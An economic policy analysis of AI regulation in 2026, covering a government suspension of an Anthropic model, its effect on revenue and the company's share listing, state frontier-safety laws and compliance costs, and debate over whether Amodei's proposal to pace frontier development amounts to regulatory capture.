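Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that three days were too few for customers to start depending on the model, and that revenue figures more than two months apart can't show the effect of the suspension. But at least one customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court over its lost access.

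Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but the suspension is unlikely to be a main cause, since it ended on the quarter's first day. Mowshowitz blames stronger rival models, a possible seasonal dip and Fable's data-retention terms. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledges that this hurts it with customers. The retention policy may have cost Anthropic more than the 19-day suspension did, because the policy continued after the model came back.

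The withdrawal posed risks to investors beyond lost sales. FutureSearch kept its median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut its estimate of the chance of a share listing by late May 2027 from 88 to 78 per cent and the bottom of its valuation range from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of that damage reversed once the restrictions ended, and Anthropic listed in November.

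The prospectus warns that similar action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also covers an older dispute over military use of Claude, in which Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off those models (Fortune, 2026). Nolan adds that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such protection would work like a price cut if, for instance, Anthropic had to refund customers whenever the government disabled a model.

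### Whether review protects the leaders

The argument that review helps established companies rests partly on unequal access to the rules. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Participants also need high-security storage, detailed access logs and staff who can deal with officials. OpenAI, for example, kept technical experts in Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6.

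A newcomer would also find it harder to fund the delay. A start-up that spends $300 million a month and has no earlier model to sell would have to raise another $300 million from investors to get through a 30-day review. OpenAI could keep selling its previous model during the review. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) fears that licensing could become a "competitive moat" around the established firms.

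But the government reviews only the strongest closed models, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A company six months behind the frontier can therefore launch when it likes and has an extra month to compete with the leaders' older models. Review would become a barrier only if that company caught up, as xAI did within 17 months of its founding. The prospect of review could discourage investors from funding an attempt to catch up, but there is no sign yet that it has.

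So far the measures have cost the leading AI companies money without noticeably weakening competition between them. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent three weeks after its full release.

Good relations with the administration may matter more than size. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. In June, Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the Defense Department, received a compulsory letter, while OpenAI received a request. This difference is consistent with favoritism, but also with officials improvising. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the review process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Even Tech Policy Press, which considers review before release reasonable in principle, wants published standards for judging it.

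### Open-weight and foreign models

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the Commerce Department's letter could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Review before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, yet the White House framework excludes open models. Legal limits may be one reason for the exclusion. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

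A developer could avoid the delay by publishing its model's weights, but independent hosts would then sell the same model at close to the cost of serving it. Anthropic would give up an 85 per cent gross margin to avoid a month's delay. Nvidia has much less to lose, because it makes its money from chips and benefits when more companies run models. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

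Chinese developers don't have to wait for an American review. A 30-day delay would cut the leaders' four-month head start over the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, by about a quarter. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6 became widely available. With a full 30-day delay from 26 June, GPT-5.6 would have come out ten days after Kimi K3.

Even a short delay can sharply reduce what a buyer will pay. The buyer in the earlier example loses $45 on each failure. If DeepSeek's next model succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the next Claude Opus 95 per cent, the buyer would pay up to $2.58 for the new Opus. If a review held up its release, Anthropic could sell only the current Opus, which also succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The buyer would then pay no more than DeepSeek's price of 33 cents.

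Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warns that the American limits could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Those customers have particular reason to be cautious because the June letter was aimed at foreign nationals. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. If American companies learn to check nationality, the government could cut off only foreign customers next time. A foreign bank that builds its software on Claude would then need a second supplier that Washington can't switch off, such as an open-weight model running on the bank's own computers.

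## Safety laws, the proposal to pace development, and the charge of regulatory capture

California has imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers since January 2026, before the federal order of June. New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027, and the EU's AI Act already covers general-purpose models. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for much stronger rules. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". If Sacks is right, safety rules could give the leading companies power over prices that they have lacked in 2026.

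### Duties, thresholds and fines

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500m of yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500m of yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
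| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and its training data; above the threshold, also assess risks, report incidents and secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

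None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training or selling a model, so they are much milder than the licensing that critics of the June order fear. The state fines are very small for the leading companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes. A European fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue at that pace would cost it about $2 billion, more than three times its third-quarter operating loss.

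### What compliance costs

Few people have estimated the cost of complying with frontier AI laws, and the best-known figures concern other rules. In a study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI product would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. In PwC's *GDPR Preparedness Pulse Survey* (2017), conducted before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, 68 per cent of the larger US companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million preparing for the regulation, and another 9 per cent expected to spend more.

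A frontier developer that spent $10 million a year could pay for 20 staff at $300,000 each and $4 million of outside tests and audits.

| Company | Yearly revenue | $10m as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A firm at the state threshold | $0.5bn | 2% |
| Zhipu, at its August pace | $1.6bn | 0.6% |
| OpenAI, at its November pace | $50bn | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace | $68bn | 0.015% |

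The firm at the threshold spends 136 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as Anthropic does. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a company with more models and more customers has more to test and more incidents to report. But Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks years before any law required one, so the laws add less to their costs than to the costs of a company starting from nothing.

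Even 2 per cent is small compared with the other costs of competing at the frontier. A cost of $10 million is unlikely to deter a firm that can pay for research on even Zhipu's scale.

### Below the line and just above it

Legislators chose high thresholds so that small companies would be exempt from most of these duties. A start-up with little revenue can therefore train a very large model in California without publishing a full safety framework, though it must still report critical incidents.

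The computing threshold probably also exempts many of the cheap Chinese models that hold down American prices. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 50 billion active parameters, so DeepSeek would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, but it would have to add a great deal to reach the threshold. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which a model like V4 Pro could well exceed.

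A firm whose revenue grows just past $500 million earns less than one that stops just short, because it takes on compliance costs. If its gross margin is 26 per cent, like Zhipu's, it needs an extra $38 million of revenue to cover $10 million of them. At Anthropic's margin of 85 per cent, it needs only $12 million.

Some companies do limit their growth for this reason. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which labour laws impose many extra duties. AI companies have less reason to stay below a size threshold, because successful ones such as Zhipu grow past it quickly.

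The EU's rules have no revenue threshold. A company with €100 million of revenue could face a fine of €15 million, or 15 per cent of that revenue, while the limit for Anthropic is 3 per cent. Companies that adapt someone else's model have more protection, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

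### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law built on five principles. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, with power to block its release or its training.
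- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The government would hold back models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human help. Amodei thinks models could soon do this by themselves. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that capabilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control to keep up. Commercial competition makes this worse, because a company that stops to fix a problem loses customers to one that doesn't.

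Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the November essay, he is also confident that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles although no law requires it to. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

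OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but Parekh points out that they don't specify a waiting period or a role for government.

### Sacks's charge and the replies to it

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's objection that compliance is a fixed cost, easy for a large laboratory with "a single model family" but unworkable for companies that run many small, specialised models. Sacks would be right if Amodei's rules applied to every model, because a business with 200 small models couldn't spend $10 million, or even $100,000, on each.

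As drafted, though, the rules don't cover those businesses. The danger is that legislators might extend the rules to them. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which people can download and alter. That is a reason to regulate such models, but doing so would also create the problem Sacks describes.

Critics of Anthropic's motives have pointed to its finances too. Doescher (2026) claims in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needs AI to keep its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Anthropic called for a pause earlier in the year, days after confidentially filing for a share listing, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. Thompson (2026) accepts in *Frontier Overhangs* that the September proposal may be sincere but argues that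 it would also benefit the frontier laboratories strategically.

Amodei answers the general charge by arguing that the risks are real and voluntary restraint isn't enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks had already responded to the September essay by telling the laboratories to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone takes the whole loss. If Anthropic's next model would otherwise have led for four months, releasing it six weeks late would shorten that lead by about a third.

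Some details of the proposal don't fit the capture theory well. A company trying to protect itself would normally want one lenient federal law to replace stricter state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei's demand that a federal law be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei also says that complying with the rules shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. However, a patchwork of strict state laws costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, which is consistent with the capture theory.

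Other critics think the plan asks too little of Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to competitive pressure. One would expect a short wait from a company that fears losing ground to rivals who don't have to wait, so the 14 days don't show whether Amodei would welcome a longer wait for everyone.

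Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself and observes that Anthropic is currently winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise supports regulation but not rules that Anthropic and OpenAI write. On this view, the law could be needed and the companies could still bend it in their favor.

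### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

George Stigler, whose definition of a barrier to entry appears in the first section, also wrote the classic account of capture. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries seek regulation because the state can give them things they can't get in the market, such as subsidies, limits on entry and restrictions on substitutes. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby for these benefits, while the millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't organise against them. Stigler gives the example of American weight limits for lorries in the 1930s, which states tended to make stricter where railways carried goods over short distances and lorries threatened them most.

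The theory explains why a company might want a rule, but the company's support for the rule isn't proof of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) also ask for evidence that the industry intended to turn policy away from the public interest and that its actions succeeded. Nobody can show that success yet because Amodei's plan isn't law. The public also has a strong interest in preventing the harms the plan describes.

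A more useful test is whether the rule would raise Anthropic's profits. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can benefit from a rule that raises both its own costs and its rivals'. The firm gains if, at the quantity it was already selling, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does.

Suppose a rule raises the cost of supplying a million tokens by 10 cents for Anthropic and by $1 for a smaller rival. If the market price rises by 50 cents, Anthropic makes 40 cents more on every million tokens and the rival makes 50 cents less. Williamson (1968), in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, describes a case of this kind in American coal mining, where a union wage agreement raised costs much less for large mechanised mines than for small ones that relied on manual labour.

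For this to happen in AI, the rule has to raise rivals' marginal costs or drive some of them out of the market. Customers must also have no good suppliers that the rule doesn't cover, and the remaining companies must not undercut one another.

The state laws do not meet the first condition. A rival that spends $10 million a year on safety reports still has the same cost for each extra token, so it has no reason to charge more per token. The laws would affect prices only if the fixed cost made the rival leave the market. In the earlier example, staying at the frontier costs $30 billion a year, and each developer keeps 60 cents of every dollar of revenue after its other costs. Four equal developers in a $220 billion market could each cover that $30 billion and have $3 billion a year left. Compliance would have to cost each of them more than $3 billion a year, 300 times the assumed $10 million,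 before the market had room for only three.

The power to block training that Amodei proposes could be a much bigger barrier. Parekh calls the combination of mandatory testing and capability thresholds "close to a license to train". Like the federal review, it would be hardest on a newcomer with no earlier model to sell while waiting. A regulator could also come to depend on the established companies for expertise. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory may start to adopt its staff's views. David Beim's 2009 report for the New York Federal Reserve found this problem among bank supervisors.

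But the barrier would apply only at the frontier, so developers just behind it would catch up if the leaders had to stop. According to Parekh's analysis, Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most in most cases. If American companies waited and Chinese ones didn't, the quality advantage that lets Anthropic charge more would shrink.

Amodei therefore wants tighter export controls alongside the domestic rules. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the export controls, since they cost Anthropic very little, though concern for national security would also be a reason to support them.

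### Whether a slower race would close the losses

The leading companies could also gain if they all had to slow down, because each model would have longer to earn back its development cost. Sacks's objection doesn't cover this gain, which they would get even if small companies paid nothing.

The waiting period wouldn't delay a model's release. Anthropic could start selling a new model on the first day while its own researchers went on using the old one. Its successor would arrive later only to the extent that research was slower without the new model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the successor by

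*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it made about $500 million of gross profit a month, and needed about $3 billion more to repay GPT-5's development. Here is what a wait of 60 to 90 days would have added:

| Effect of the new model on research | Delay to its successor | Extra gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10–15 days | $0.17–0.25bn |
| Twice as fast | 30–45 days | $0.5–0.75bn |
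| Research can't proceed without it | 60–90 days | $1–1.5bn |

Even the last row, the most generous case possible, leaves at least half of the gap. The middle row is probably generous too. According to The Straits Times, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but that measures the effect of all Anthropic's AI tools, not the newest model's advantage over its predecessor.

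The delays would add up over several generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version postponed it by 37 days. They conclude that these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing might provide. The delays are also too short to change the industry's finances much.

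Even the $1.5 billion assumes that total research costs stay the same when a model stays on sale for longer. OpenAI was spending about $1.25 billion a month on research before GPT-5's launch. Three more months at that rate would have cost $3.75 billion, so its losses would have grown. Keeping a model on sale for longer helps only if companies also spend less on research each month.

A rule that made frontier AI developers cut their research computing could save them a lot of money. In the third quarter Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion. If research took 60 per cent of it, cutting research computing by a fifth would have saved about $1.2 billion, twice the quarter's operating loss. Short-term contracts made up half of the bill, so Anthropic could have stopped renting some of those chips fairly soon. Anthropic couldn't safely make such a cut alone, but nobody would fall behind if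 every developer had to make it. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on this race may not be the best sales pitch.

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971. Tobacco companies had spent heavily on advertisements that mostly took customers from each other. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that the ban reduced competition among them. An agreement between AI companies to slow research could also reduce competition, and without a law permitting it, the agreement might breach antitrust rules. Saunders reports that the laboratories asked for an antitrust bill and that Congress has already written one.

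But Amodei doesn't favour the version of pacing that would save Anthropic the most. In September the essay offered a choice between limiting the computing that companies use for research and blocking models that lack safeguards. Amodei now prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making them safer. A company that mainly wanted to end an expensive race would have had good reason to choose limits on computing. Blocking a model after a company has paid to develop it saves very little money, and Anthropic must pay for most of the computing it has ordered no matter how slowly it trains its models.

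### What happened after other rules took effect

The GDPR provides the best-known evidence that a rule can strengthen large technology companies without being designed to. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Soon after enforcement began in May 2018, sites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

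Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022), a study of about 110,000 websites, also found that Google gained market share in advertising and analytics.

The effects on small firms look larger in other markets. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of existing apps to the GDPR and find that the number of new apps fell by half. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimate that profits fell by 8 per cent on average among companies exposed to the rules. The fall was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, and they found no significant effect for large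 ones.

These results are good reason to take Sacks's argument about fixed costs seriously, but the American state laws will probably have smaller effects than the GDPR did. The GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, while the state laws put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million of revenue. The GDPR also took away data that many small firms had relied on, so they lost income as well as paying for lawyers. The studies of websites measured suppliers' shares, not prices, so we can't work out from the 17 per cent increase in concentration how much more anybody paid.

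The effect on buyers' choice of supplier could carry over more easily. Websites could be liable for how their suppliers used data, which gave them a reason to choose well-known ones. A bank buying AI services might likewise insist on the audits and safety reports that Illinois and California require, even from a developer the laws exempt. The exemption would then do little to help that developer win the bank's business.

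The American cement industry is a better comparison for Amodei's stronger proposals. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) examined the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which barely changed the cost of producing cement at existing plants but made it considerably more expensive to open a new one. Fewer firms entered, and Ryan estimates that the loss of competition cost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An estimate based only on the running costs of existing plants would have left out nearly all of this loss.

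A licence to train frontier models could work in the same way. Established developers would adapt, and customers would be harmed mainly by the absence of companies that never tried to enter the market. That harm would be hard to see in the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic and would take years to affect prices. However, cement is expensive to transport, so a builder in Ohio gains little from a new plant in another country, whereas an AI customer there can download an open-weight model from anywhere, as long as the law allows it.
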